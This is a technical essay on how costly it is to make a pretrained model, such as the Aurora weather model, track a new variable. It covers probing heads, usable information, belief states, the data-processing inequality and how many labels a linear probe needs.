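# The cost of making a pretrained model track a new variable

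## What is being added, and what counts as its cost

In much of machine learning, engineers now train a large neural network on a broad prediction task, at great expense, and then adapt it to particular jobs for much less. Some of those jobs require a quantity that the original task did not. The cost of adding such a quantity, and whether that cost stays small for every quantity, depend on how much of the necessary computation the network already does.

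*A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024) describes Aurora, a weather-forecasting network with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters. Aurora takes two global weather maps six hours apart, with values for wind, temperature, humidity and pressure, and predicts the map for six hours later. Training took 150,000 rounds of correction against archived weather and simulations, which ran for about two and a half weeks on 32 graphics processors. Aurora is now a *pretrained model*, meaning a network already trained at large scale on a general prediction task before anyone asks it for something new. Between input and output, it converts the maps into long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Taken together as a vector, these activations are the model's *representation* of the input.

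Soil moisture was not among Aurora's variables, either as output or as input. The nearest thing in its training data was a fixed map of soil types. Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes*, set out to get soil moisture from it anyway. The water in the top metre of ground thus became a *target variable*, the quantity that the model is now to track. They left all of Aurora's weights unchanged, which made it a *frozen model*, and trained a small second network, a *head*, to map the representation to soil moisture. The head had about 300,000 parameters, one for every 4,300 in Aurora. Training it took *labels*, each of which pairs an input with the true or measured value of the target variable, and the team had 17,000 of them. (The simplest possible head, a bare weighted sum of the activations, goes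 by the name of *linear probe*. Theirs was somewhat richer.)

For comparison, the researchers also *fine-tuned* Aurora, letting the new training change the model's own weights, and gave this version the current soil moisture as an additional input. Both approaches need a *sensor*, a source of measurements. Engineers may need it only to produce labels during training, or they may have to keep it running as a permanent input. Here the soil values came from sensors only indirectly, through ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

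### How remote a variable can be

How hard the head's task is depends on the variable's *remoteness*, meaning how far it is from being readable in the representation. There are four cases.

1. The variable is linearly readable, so that a weighted sum of the activations yields it. A shopkeeper finds the day's takings by adding up the tills.
2. The variable is present, but only a nonlinear head can extract it. Anyone with a room's length and width on paper has its area too, but must multiply to get it.
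3. The inputs determine the variable, but the representation does not contain it. A clerk who read a letter and noted only the sender cannot say how long the letter was, though a second look would settle it.
4. The inputs do not determine the variable. No study of a photograph of a closed suitcase will establish the suitcase's weight.

These are points on a scale, and the borders between the first three depend on which heads one allows. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the dependence exact. Let $V$ be the set of permitted heads, $R$ the representation and $Y$ the target variable. Write $H_V(Y \mid R)$ for the smallest average error (as negative log-probability) that any head in $V$ can reach when it predicts $Y$ from $R$, and $H_V(Y)$ for the smallest error it can reach without $R$. The usable information is the difference:

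$$I_V(R \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid R)$$

If $V$ contains only linear heads with errors of a fixed Gaussian shape, this reduces to the familiar share of variance explained, multiplied by the variance. If $V$ contains every possible function, it becomes Shannon's mutual information, which is a poor guide to cost. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans but are useless to anyone without the computing power to decrypt them. *Conditional probing* (2021) gives the corollary that, when all functions are allowed, representations connected by a one-to-one mapping are equally useful, so a network that only scrambled its inputs reversibly would rank equal to one that made the answer easy to read.

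Saying that a variable is "present in the representation" means little unless the head's power is limited. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about maps that match a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm. Under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map is unrestricted. The paper's maps reached a perfect score on a sentence-completion task with language models whose weights were still random. A sufficiently powerful head computes the variable itself, with almost no contribution from the pretrained model, so the head's cost counts as part of the cost of adding the variable.

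One can impose the limit in steps, by polynomial degree. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if a family of heads is small and does not depend on the arbitrary coordinates in which a network stores its activations, it must consist of polynomials up to a fixed degree. Linear probes are the degree-one case. For a representation of 1,000 numbers, a linear probe with a single output has 1,001 coefficients and a full quadratic head has about half a million, so Lee and Kondor use a restricted quadratic form in practice.

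The first two cases can both occur in one network, at different layers. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) compares heads on a model that forecasts series such as weather and electricity use. A small nonlinear head recovers properties like volatility about as well from the first layer as from later ones. A linear probe improves only after a later layer has re-encoded the same information.

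*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports how often each case occurred across 72 pairings of a language model with a task. In 61 of them, the model's own output layer was enough to extract the answer from intermediate activations. A lightly corrected version of that layer worked for one more, a two-layer nonlinear head worked for another five, and no decoder worked for the remaining five. On a task about the colours of objects, the nonlinear head placed the right answer among its ten best guesses 82 to 88 percent of the time, but this is not good evidence of success because it scored 88 to 99 percent on a control task.

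Failures need similar care, because an untried head might have worked. There is stronger evidence of real loss when a richer head barely helps. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) examines spatial relations in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. At the last layer, replacing a linear probe with a nonlinear head raised the score only from 0.066 to 0.086, while a linear baseline given only the list of words present scored 0.359. This suggests the third case rather than the second.

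The choice of head does not change which variables fall in the fourth case. Computation can make information usable, as decryption does, but it cannot supply information that the inputs lack. Soil moisture falls partly in this case. Moisture in the root zone reflects the weather of past weeks or months, so Otero, Özer and colleagues (2026), in *Skillful Data-Driven Subseasonal Soil Moisture Forecasting*, gave their specialised forecaster 90 days of daily maps, including maps of soil moisture. Two snapshots six hours apart cannot contain all that history, but they do narrow the range of likely values. For example, soil in a desert is probably dry on most days.

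### What there is to pay

The first requirement is labels, because nobody can train a head without them. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) propose grading a representation by the number of labels a head needs before its error falls below a chosen tolerance. This measures remoteness in labels, but the number depends on the tolerance as much as on the variable. In their example, each input is a string of *d* bits, and the target is whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd. One representation is the right answer with occasional random errors, so a head that uses it is accurate immediately but never improves. Another is the raw bits, which are useless at first, but somewhat more than *d* labels are normally enough to work out the hidden positions, after which every prediction is correct.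 Which representation needs fewer labels therefore depends on whether the tolerance allows the first one's errors.

Raw label counts can also be misleading. Each of the 17,000 soil moisture labels was a map of more than a million grid points, although training used only the points on land.

Papers report computation more readily than any other cost. It includes training the head or changing the weights, and also running the frozen model to produce the representations the head trains on. Having to run the frozen model is presumably why Lehmann and colleagues' tiny heads trained only about twice as fast as the whole of Aurora.

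The cost of sensors is easy to overlook because somebody else has often paid for them. Each of Bodnar and colleagues' adaptations of Aurora took a small team four to eight weeks. They attribute that speed to the data left by decades of research into traditional forecasting. A variable with no such archive would first need instruments and then a long period of data collection.

The remaining cost is any accuracy lost on the added variable compared with a model trained on it from the start. Fair comparisons are hard to find. The frozen model's error on soil moisture was more than ten times that of the fine-tuned one, but the fine-tuned model also had soil moisture as an input, so the gap reflects both the new weights and the extra input. Starting from a pretrained model can also improve accuracy. When Bodnar and colleagues fine-tuned Aurora to forecast air pollution, it beat the same design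 trained from scratch on the pollution data by 54 percent on average. The pollution archive was short, and the model trained from scratch had to learn the weather from it as well.

How much adding a variable takes, relative to pretraining, depends on whether one measures computation, data or working time. To add ocean waves to Aurora, Bodnar and colleagues ran 24,000 training steps on 8 processors, compared with 150,000 on 32 for pretraining. Multiplying steps by processors gives 4 percent of the pretraining computation, leaving aside a further stage for longer forecasts. The wave archive's 8,770 time steps are less than a tenth of one percent of the 10.97 million used in pretraining. Adding air pollution took 49,500 training steps, most of them on 16 processors, and started from a version of Aurora with a shorter pretraining, so the same calculations give about 27 percent for computation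 and half of one percent for data. The computation figures are rough because the computation per step varies with the resolution of the maps and the number of variables. Both additions fell within the same range of working time, four to eight weeks. None of these ratios includes the work of creating the archives, which could exceed everything else for a variable that nobody has measured.

Costs also differ in how often they recur. Pretraining is done once per model, and all later variables share its cost. Each new variable needs its own head and labels, while a permanent sensor costs money for as long as the model is in use. Retraining can move a variable's cost into the shared pretraining cost. In *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) retrained the forecaster of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts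 (ECMWF) with soil moisture among its variables from the beginning, which took about three days on a supercomputer. The same run added fourteen new fields, including soil temperature, snowfall and cloud cover, an average of about five hours per field. Adding a fifteenth later would take another three-day run or a separate head.

If the data exist, adding a variable never has to take more computation than training a new model from scratch with that variable included. This limit is higher for some variables than for others. According to *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026), the version with ocean waves has the same 253 million parameters as the atmosphere-only version, but the developers enlarged the network to 539 million parameters for the ocean and sea ice. A larger network takes more computation to train and to run for each forecast.

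The amount of training needed to add a variable bears on an argument about artificial agents. Most of what would make an agent competent at one goal, such as a grasp of how materials and people behave, would serve it for nearly any other. A designer might therefore build a general model of the world once and attach goals to it afterwards. An unusual goal is then easy to attach only if the model can easily learn to track the variable it mentions. For example, an agent meant to keep the world's soils moist has to predict how moist the soils would be under each plan it considers. If adding such an ability always took only a small fraction of the training used in pretraining, that would support the strong orthogonality thesis, which Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* states as the claim that an agent pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond the difficulty of achieving that goal. If variables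 further from what the model already computes take more training to add, then only goals close to what it already computes are easy to attach.

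## Which variables survive training for prediction

Training a network to predict repeatedly adjusts its weights to reduce prediction error. This tends to make the network represent variables that improve its predictions. It may also represent variables that never improve them, but for reasons other than reducing error.

How much of the past a good predictor has to keep is a question with an exact answer. A *sufficient statistic* is a summary that predicts the future as well as the full record does. If $x_{1:t}$ is the record up to time $t$, and $b_t$ is a summary computed from it, then $b_t$ is sufficient when

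$$P(x_{t+1:T} \mid b_t) = P(x_{t+1:T} \mid x_{1:t})$$

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues call any summary with this property a *belief state* in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), and an optimal predictor needs nothing more. Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics* (2001) shows that the smallest such summary treats two histories as the same if and only if every possible future has the same probability after each.

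Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, offer a process small enough to work through by hand. A machine emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and starts again. An observer sees the digits but not the machine's position in the cycle, which is its hidden state. The belief state here is a row $\eta$ of three probabilities, one for each position: about to emit the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random digit. When a digit $x$ arrives, the observer updates the row by

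$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where the entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the machine, in position $i$, emits $x$ and moves to position $j$. The denominator (with $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones) makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the observer starts by assigning probability one third to each position and sees a 0. The fixed 0 is twice as likely as the random digit to be the source, so the next digit is the fixed 1 with probability two thirds and the fixed 0 with probability one third. A 1 then arrives, which rules out the fixed 0, and the observer knows that the next digit is random. Whichever digit comes, the machine returns to its fixed 0. The histories 010 and 011 therefore have exactly the same future, and a predictor can merge them into one belief state without increasing its error. If the last random digit later becomes a target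 variable, it will be missing from the merged representation even though the input contained it, which is the third case of remoteness.

After either history, 01 or 10, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The digit after that is certain to be 0 if the history was 01, but has only a one in four chance of being 0 if it was 10. A predictor of only the next digit could merge the two histories at that point, but a belief state has to keep them separate.

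### The limit on any head

Once a representation has merged two inputs, no later computation on it can tell them apart. The general statement is the *data-processing inequality*. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the target variable, $R$ the representation computed from $X$, and $h$ any head. With $I$ for Shannon's mutual information,

$$I(h(R); Y) \le I(R; Y) \le I(X; Y)$$

If 010 and 011 have the same representation, a head trained to output the random digit will be right half the time, however many parameters it has or labels it is trained on. The decryption example from Xu and colleagues is consistent with this, because decrypting a message only makes its information easier to use. Recovering the digit requires going back to the input or changing the weights that produced the representation.

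Language models almost never merge different inputs into exactly the same activations. The standard transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its computation at each position can use results from earlier positions. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one over the random starting weights, two different prompts give a transformer different activations at the last token, and that ordinary training preserves this. The researchers also compared 100,000 prompts pairwise, about five billion pairs, and found no two with the same activations in any model or layer they tried.

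Nikolaou and colleagues also give a method for recovering a prompt from the activations at every position of a layer. It tries out candidate tokens one position at a time, runs the network on them, and keeps the token whose activations match. On GPT-2 Small, an early language model, it recovered 20-token prompts without error in 28 seconds on average. But this only gives back the input, and the target variable still has to be computed from it, so recovering the prompt does little to reduce the compute needed. For language models, then, the strict form of the third case hardly arises, and the practical question is whether a head that uses little compute can find the variable. The proof covers strings of tokens, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for networks that take in images or sound.

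### Belief states in trained predictors

There is good evidence that transformers trained only to predict the next token form belief states. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of processes like the digit machine and looked for a linear map from activations to the true belief state. For a process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and the map recovered that fractal from 64-dimensional activations. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the map's output collapsed to a point.

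In that process, however, different belief states also give different next-token probabilities, so the network might have been representing only those probabilities. A second process can distinguish these possibilities because many of its 36 belief states share the same next-token probabilities. It emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between true belief states closely ($R^2 = 0.95$) and distances between next-token probabilities poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network therefore kept distinctions that it didn't need to predict the next token. These distinctions could be read from all the layers together but not from the last layer alone, where information irrelevant to the immediate output can disappear. Someone who attaches a head to the last layer could therefore wrongly conclude that the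 model lacks the variable.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extend the result to six openly available language models that had never trained on such processes. They gave the models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden-state processes, 30 of them newly designed. The models' predictions stabilised within the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. After that, a linear map from the best layer recovered the belief states with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four families of processes, it did better than a map from the true next-token probabilities could. When the researchers overwrote the activations with those for a different belief state, the models' predictions moved towards what the new belief implied.

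That $R^2$ is probably somewhat inflated, because activations from sequences with little or no memory also gave surprisingly high scores for three of the four example processes. Balcells and colleagues picked processes that these models predict well, so their results show that large models can form belief states for a process first encountered in a prompt, but not how often they do.

Next-token training also does not guarantee a belief state. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024) prove this in *The Belief State Transformer* with two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. The second letter is always C, so a predictor can give A and B the same representation and still predict it perfectly. The first letter matters for predicting the third, but by then the predictor can represent AC and BC differently. A transformer can do this by looking up the first letter again, which Teoh and colleagues give as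 the reason it doesn't need to carry everything forward. The representation after one letter therefore does not determine the future, even though the model predicts each next letter as well as possible.

A model trained to predict several tokens at once can still lose a variable that determines how those tokens are related. In the sequences DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, the last two letters match after D and differ after S. But each of those letters is equally likely to be A or B after either opening letter, so a model that predicts them separately can merge D with S.

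Both theorems describe what an optimal predictor could do, and trained networks may well do better, as the experiments above suggest. Hu and colleagues' remedy is to train a model on the beginning and end of a sequence together, so that it predicts the token after the beginning and the token before the end. Teoh and colleagues add a small network that predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. An ideal solution to either task contains a belief state. But this guarantee covers only variables that help predict the future, so it would not cover the digit machine's last random digit.

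Ordinary next-token training can produce more than the next token requires. To explain why, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) divides the training signal for a given position into three parts. The first comes from predicting the next token. The second comes from errors at later positions, which look up what this position has stored. The third comes from elsewhere in the text, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position and a computation learned where it is useful also runs where it is not.

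They tested this on sequences that begin with random tokens and continue with whichever token was most frequent in that opening. During the opening, tracking the most frequent token so far doesn't help predict the next one. Small transformers represented it anyway, though least reliably when the researchers had blocked both indirect signals. In their experiments on the board game Othello, variables that depend only on indirect signals were also more fragile.

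### A relevant bit that cannot be predicted

The variables discussed so far were useful for prediction in at least some cases. In *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, Pendharkar (2026) examines a variable that is useful only for choosing actions. The main environment is a stream of 12-by-12-pixel grey images with a moving, fully predictable background and a patch in one corner that shows a single bit. An agent takes an action at each step.

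The two-by-two design varies whether the bit is controllable (the agent's action changes it) and whether it is relevant (the agent earns a reward when its action matches the bit). A separate setting determines the probability that an uncontrollable bit keeps its value from one step to the next, which ranges from 0.5 (a fresh coin toss every time) to 1 (constant). Predictability can therefore vary while relevance stays the same. The main results use 0.5.

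Pendharkar trained the same encoder, the network that turns an image into a representation, with six objectives. *Pixel reconstruction* rebuilds the image. *Plain self-prediction* predicts the encoder's own next representation and never returns to pixels, an approach known as a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One variant of it also receives the action, and another adds a term that favours what the agent can control. *Inverse dynamics* infers which action the agent took. The sixth objective, *reward-grounded* training, adds reward labels to self-prediction. A linear probe then tried to read the bit, with 0.50 as the score for guessing. These are the average accuracies over three runs:

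| Objective | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel reconstruction | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain self-prediction | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Self-prediction given the action | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Self-prediction favouring control | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Inverse dynamics, informative actions | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
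| Reward-grounded | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The last column shows that plain self-prediction left the bit unreadable (0.51 in the main comparison), while pixel reconstruction and reward-grounded training preserved it perfectly. Inverse dynamics preserved it only because the actions in that run mostly matched the bit. With random actions, its score fell to 0.52. The ordering was the same in a second environment, although the two variants that use actions were noisier there, at about 0.6.

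The encoder had learned something, because its representations in the main environment still varied along about 40 independent directions, but none of those directions carried the bit. When Pendharkar widened the representation from 16 numbers to 1,024, the score for plain self-prediction rose only from 0.51 to 0.56, so size was not the obstacle.

Pendharkar attributes the loss to unpredictability, but the first two columns suggest a broader cause. Self-prediction that received the action also dropped the controllable bit, even though the action helps determine that bit's next value. This is probably because the target in self-prediction is the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder. If the encoder omits the bit, the bit disappears from the target too, so the omission causes no error. A model that predicts real data, such as the next word or tomorrow's temperature, cannot lower its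 error by changing its target, though it can still drop a coin toss that doesn't affect later data.

A small number of labels fixed the problem. The probe reached 0.72 with rewards attached to 1 percent of the 20,000 training steps, 0.77 with 2 percent, and 1.00 with 5 percent. Pendharkar's threshold for counting a variable as retained is 0.75, so 2 percent, or 400 labels, was just enough. Each reward label is in effect a label for the target variable, because the action and the reward together reveal the bit. These labels were used while the encoder was still training, so the results do not show what a head added afterwards would require. The linear probe was such a head, and it did no better than guessing on the finished self-predictive encoder.

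Pendharkar suggests that a small reward-trained adapter on a frozen encoder might be enough. But if the bit is absent from the encoder's output, the data-processing inequality implies that an adapter that sees only that output cannot recover it. The adapter would then need access to the image or to earlier layers. A nonlinear estimate put the information about the bit in the output at about zero, although such estimates are lower bounds and can miss some.

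This matters for the plan of building a general model first and attaching goals later. Only 400 labels were enough when the designer knew, before training the encoder, which bit the agent would need. A designer who finds out afterwards also has to retrain at least part of the encoder. These results come from tiny synthetic images, and Pendharkar makes no claim about how often natural data contain such variables or whether large pretrained models lose them.

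### Why networks often keep more than they need

Many networks keep a lot of information that their task does not require. *Readout Representation* (2025) reports that fine details of the input can be recovered from the features of vision and language models, even when those features are heavily perturbed. This is partly because the information is present before training starts. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used images of large letters made of small ones. A linear probe on one layer of an image network with random weights could identify either the large or the small letter more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 4.3 percent for guessing. Training the network to classify one of the two lowered the probe's accuracy on the other, but it stayed well above chance.

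Training therefore partly erases information it does not use. So Pendharkar's encoder may well have carried the bit when its weights were random and lost it during training, though the paper does not test this.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses that a variable can be readable from a network without playing any part in what the network does. Being able to read a variable is therefore not enough to show that it explains the network's behaviour. An added head can still read an unused variable as well as a used one, as long as the weights stay frozen. If training continues, nothing prevents the unused variable from being lost.

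Whether a variable survives training depends first on the objective. Reconstruction penalises losing anything visible, next-token prediction penalises losing whatever bears on later tokens, and self-prediction may penalise neither. When the objective doesn't penalise losing a variable, other forces still act on it. *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks* (Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) describes a balance between noise in the training updates, which expands a representation, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. If the two balance fully, the representation survives only in directions that affect the error. The paper also shows that real layers often fall short of this balance because training never fully settles, which would explain why unneeded variables fade without vanishing.

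Whether a variable survives also depends on how much space the network has to represent it. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a network that compresses 16 features into four numbers. In one arrangement, features A and B point in opposite directions, so the four numbers register only the difference between them. An input with A at 0.3 and no B produces the same four numbers as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, so no head can distinguish them. The researchers then trained the network to stop reporting B. If the encoder was frozen during this training, restoring a single number in the output layer brought back much of the detection. When the encoder could change too, a linear probe's score for B fell from 0.87 to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. Training only the other 15 outputs could also weaken B, because they competed with it for the same four numbers. More flexible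 probes still picked up traces of B.

So a shortage of room can push a variable out, but extra room, as Pendharkar's 1,024 numbers show, does not bring it in.

A variable of no direct use can also survive training if it correlates with a useful one. Inverse dynamics kept Pendharkar's bit this way once the actions depended on it. But such a variable can still be lost or weakened if an easier one provides the same information. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images in which colour and shape each predicted the label perfectly, the networks represented colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to read than it had been with random weights. Soil moisture may or may not survive in Aurora for the same reasons. Damp ground cools and moistens the air above it, which Aurora has to forecast, but Aurora also receives that air's current temperature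 and humidity, which may provide most of the information it would get from soil moisture.

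## Reading a variable with a small head on a frozen model

The direct way to find out whether a pretrained model represents a variable is to train a linear probe on the frozen model and test it on new inputs. A probe that passes needs no further work, since it can predict the variable for any input the model accepts. Training the probe takes little computation for almost any variable, but the number of labels needed can range from a hundred to several million, depending on how the model represents the variable.

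### The procedure and what each step takes

Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, trained probes to detect whether a sentence, usually from a company report, is about environmental matters, social matters or corporate governance. Their labels came from an existing dataset of 2,000 sentences per topic. Three experts had judged every sentence, making 6,000 judgements per topic. If we assume 20 seconds per judgement, the experts spent 33 hours in total on each topic. The computing for one probe took a median of 43 minutes on three to five consumer graphics cards.

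After labelling the inputs, researchers run the frozen model on each one and store the activations. Hazenoot and colleagues did this for four language models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. A transformer produces a vector for every token at every layer, so they reduced each sentence to one vector per layer by taking the last token's vector, or the average or maximum across tokens. Running a model takes roughly a third of the computation of training it on the same text, and the labelled text is a tiny fraction of the pretraining text.

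Then comes the fit. Let $r_i$ be the stored activations for input $i$, $y_i$ its label and $n$ the number of labels. *Ridge regression* picks the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w^\top r_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the error on the labelled inputs. The second penalizes large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. A single fit is so quick that *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026), which probes seven language models for 28 emotion categories with 36,308 examples, leaves probe fitting out of its computing estimate, but repeated fitting can be slow. Hazenoot and colleagues fitted a separate ridge probe to every layer but the earliest, combined the layers' scores with a second small model, and repeated all this within two nested rounds of cross-validation. This is probably why their probes took 43 minutes when a competing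 method on the same models took 12.

The last step is to test the probe on inputs that were not used to fit it. These inputs also should not be used to choose the penalty, the layer or the prompt. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* picked the layer whose activations clustered best by emotion, but did not fully keep the test examples out of that choice. It therefore claims only that the emotions are linearly recoverable, not that its scores are unbiased.

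Much of this work can be reused for a second variable. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) trains its probes on cached activations, and anyone with such a cache can add a variable without running the model again. Fitting the second probe also takes less computation. With 1,024 activations and 10,000 inputs, the first ridge probe takes about 10 billion multiplications, nearly all of them to compute how the activations vary together. A probe for a second variable, with the same inputs and penalty, reuses that result and takes about 12 million, though it needs its own labels.

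Cached activations can be reused for a new variable only if they don't depend on that variable. Hazenoot and colleagues put each sentence inside a prompt that named the topic, so each topic needed its own run of the model. They also tried seven prompts for governance, one of which was the bare sentence. The choice of prompt changed accuracy by 3 to 5 points when the probe used the last token's vector, but by only 0.6 to 2.4 points when it used the average vector. Averaged activations of bare sentences could therefore be reused for many topics with a small loss of accuracy. Storage is also a limit, since the longest prompts for the 31-billion-parameter model took more than 180 gigabytes of memory.

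### How many labels a linear probe needs

Suppose that the variable is a weighted sum of $d$ activations plus noise, $y = w^\top r + \varepsilon$, and that the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. Errors in the labels count as noise, and so does any part of the variable that the activations do not determine. Take $\lambda = 0$, which makes the probe ordinary least squares, and suppose that there are many more labels than activations. If the matrix $A$ has the $n$ stored vectors as its rows, the error in the fitted weights $\hat w$ is

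$$\hat w - w = (A^\top A)^{-1} A^\top \varepsilon$$

and its covariance is $\sigma^2 (A^\top A)^{-1}$. For large $n$, $A^\top A$ is close to $n\Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations (centred on zero). The excess error, meaning the average squared error beyond the noise itself, is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r^\top(\hat w - w)\right)^2\right] \approx \mathrm{tr}\left(\Sigma \cdot \frac{\sigma^2 \Sigma^{-1}}{n}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n}$$

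Each activation adds $\sigma^2/n$ to the error, whether or not it has anything to do with the variable.

For example, suppose the readable part of the variable has variance 1, the noise has variance 0.1, and an excess error of 0.01 is acceptable. With 1,024 activations, $n$ must be 0.1 × 1,024 / 0.01, or about 10,000 labels. If the designer knows that the variable depends only on 20 particular combinations of the activations, $d$ is 20 and about 200 labels are enough.

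These figures are slightly low because the approximation assumes that $n$ is much larger than $d$. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) derives a more accurate excess error for uncorrelated activations, $\sigma^2/(n/d - 1)$. This formula raises the two figures to about 11,300 and 220.

Their theory also covers probes with fewer labels than activations, where adding labels can increase the error. In the example with 1,024 activations, a probe without a penalty has an excess error of 0.60 with 512 labels and 0.85 with 900. The error grows without limit as the number of labels approaches 1,024, where the probe has just enough weights to fit every label exactly, including the noise. The best ridge penalty removes this peak and lowers the error to 0.57 with 512 labels and 0.33 with 900.

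Pretraining can supply the 20 combinations. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, consider $T$ earlier tasks with $n_1$ labels each, all of which depend on the same $k$ combinations of $d$ inputs. A learner works out the combinations from the earlier tasks, keeps them fixed, and fits a linear probe with $n_2$ labels for a new task. Up to constants and logarithms, its excess error is at most

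$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{kd}{n_1 T} + \frac{k}{n_2}\right)$$

The first term comes from not knowing the combinations exactly, and labels from every earlier task reduce it. The second term is the least-squares formula with $k$ in place of $d$. For noise of variance one, *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2020) proves a similar bound of $dk^2/N + k/n_2$, where $N$ is the total number of earlier labels.

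Both results require the earlier tasks to use all $k$ combinations between them. Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that if no earlier task uses one of the combinations, the data contain no information about it. A new variable that depends on that combination may then fall outside the learned representation, which is the third case of remoteness. Du and colleagues extend their bound from a list of labelled tasks to a single task with many classes, provided the classes are similarly diverse. Pretraining by next-token prediction resembles such a task, with tens of thousands of possible tokens as the classes. The theorems concern much simpler models than transformers, so they support the general pattern but not any particular number.

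Learned combinations are never exactly right, and more labels for the new task do not correct them. Tripuraneni and colleagues bound the total error by about $\delta^2 + k/n_2$, where $k$ is the number of combinations, $n_2$ is the number of labels for the new task, and $\delta$ is the sine of the largest angle between the learned combinations and the true ones. An angle of six degrees makes $\delta^2$ about 0.01. Least squares on 1,024 raw inputs has an error of about $1{,}024/n_2$, which is below 0.01 with more than roughly 100,000 labels. A frozen model therefore helps most when labels are scarce, and with enough labels it can do worse than least squares on the raw inputs.

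### Variables in weak directions

In the least-squares formula, every direction costs the same. In practice a probe usually has a penalty, fewer labels than activations, or both, and it then learns some directions much sooner than others. One can split the activations into uncorrelated directions, and the variance along each is its *eigenvalue* $\eta$. In Canatar and colleagues' theory, the share of the variable's component along that direction that the probe has learned after $n$ labels is, on average,

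$$\frac{n\eta}{n\eta + \kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the penalty $\lambda$ plus an amount that comes from the directions not yet learned. (For least squares with more labels than activations, $\kappa$ is zero, and the eigenvalue drops out.)

If $\kappa$ stays at 50, the probe has learned half of the component along a direction with variance 1 after 50 labels. Along a direction with variance 0.01, it has learned only 1 percent by then and needs 5,000 labels, a hundred times as many, to reach half. The multiple is lower if $\kappa$ falls much as labels accumulate, which happens when $\kappa$ comes mostly from directions the probe hasn't learned.

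Two variables can both be linearly readable even though one needs a hundred times as many labels as the other. A variable that pretraining never required may well lie in a weak direction, one along which the activations vary little, because nothing in the training rewarded a strong one. Rescaling the activations to equal variance in every direction does not solve this. It removes the difference between weak and strong directions, but the probe then needs labels in proportion to the full number of dimensions.

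Canatar and colleagues tested the theory on *kernel regression*, which amounts to a linear probe on a fixed and possibly infinite list of features. They used the same kernel for two tasks, distinguishing handwritten 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for both tasks, but the distinction between 0 and 1 lay more in the strongest directions, and the error on that task fell faster. The formula closely matched the measured error curves for both tasks.

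Any part of the variable that the features cannot express acts as extra noise. If a linear probe cannot capture 0.3 of the variable's variance, the noise in the earlier example rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The number of labels needed to learn the readable part also rises fourfold, from 10,000 to 40,000, or from 200 to 800 in the known 20 dimensions.

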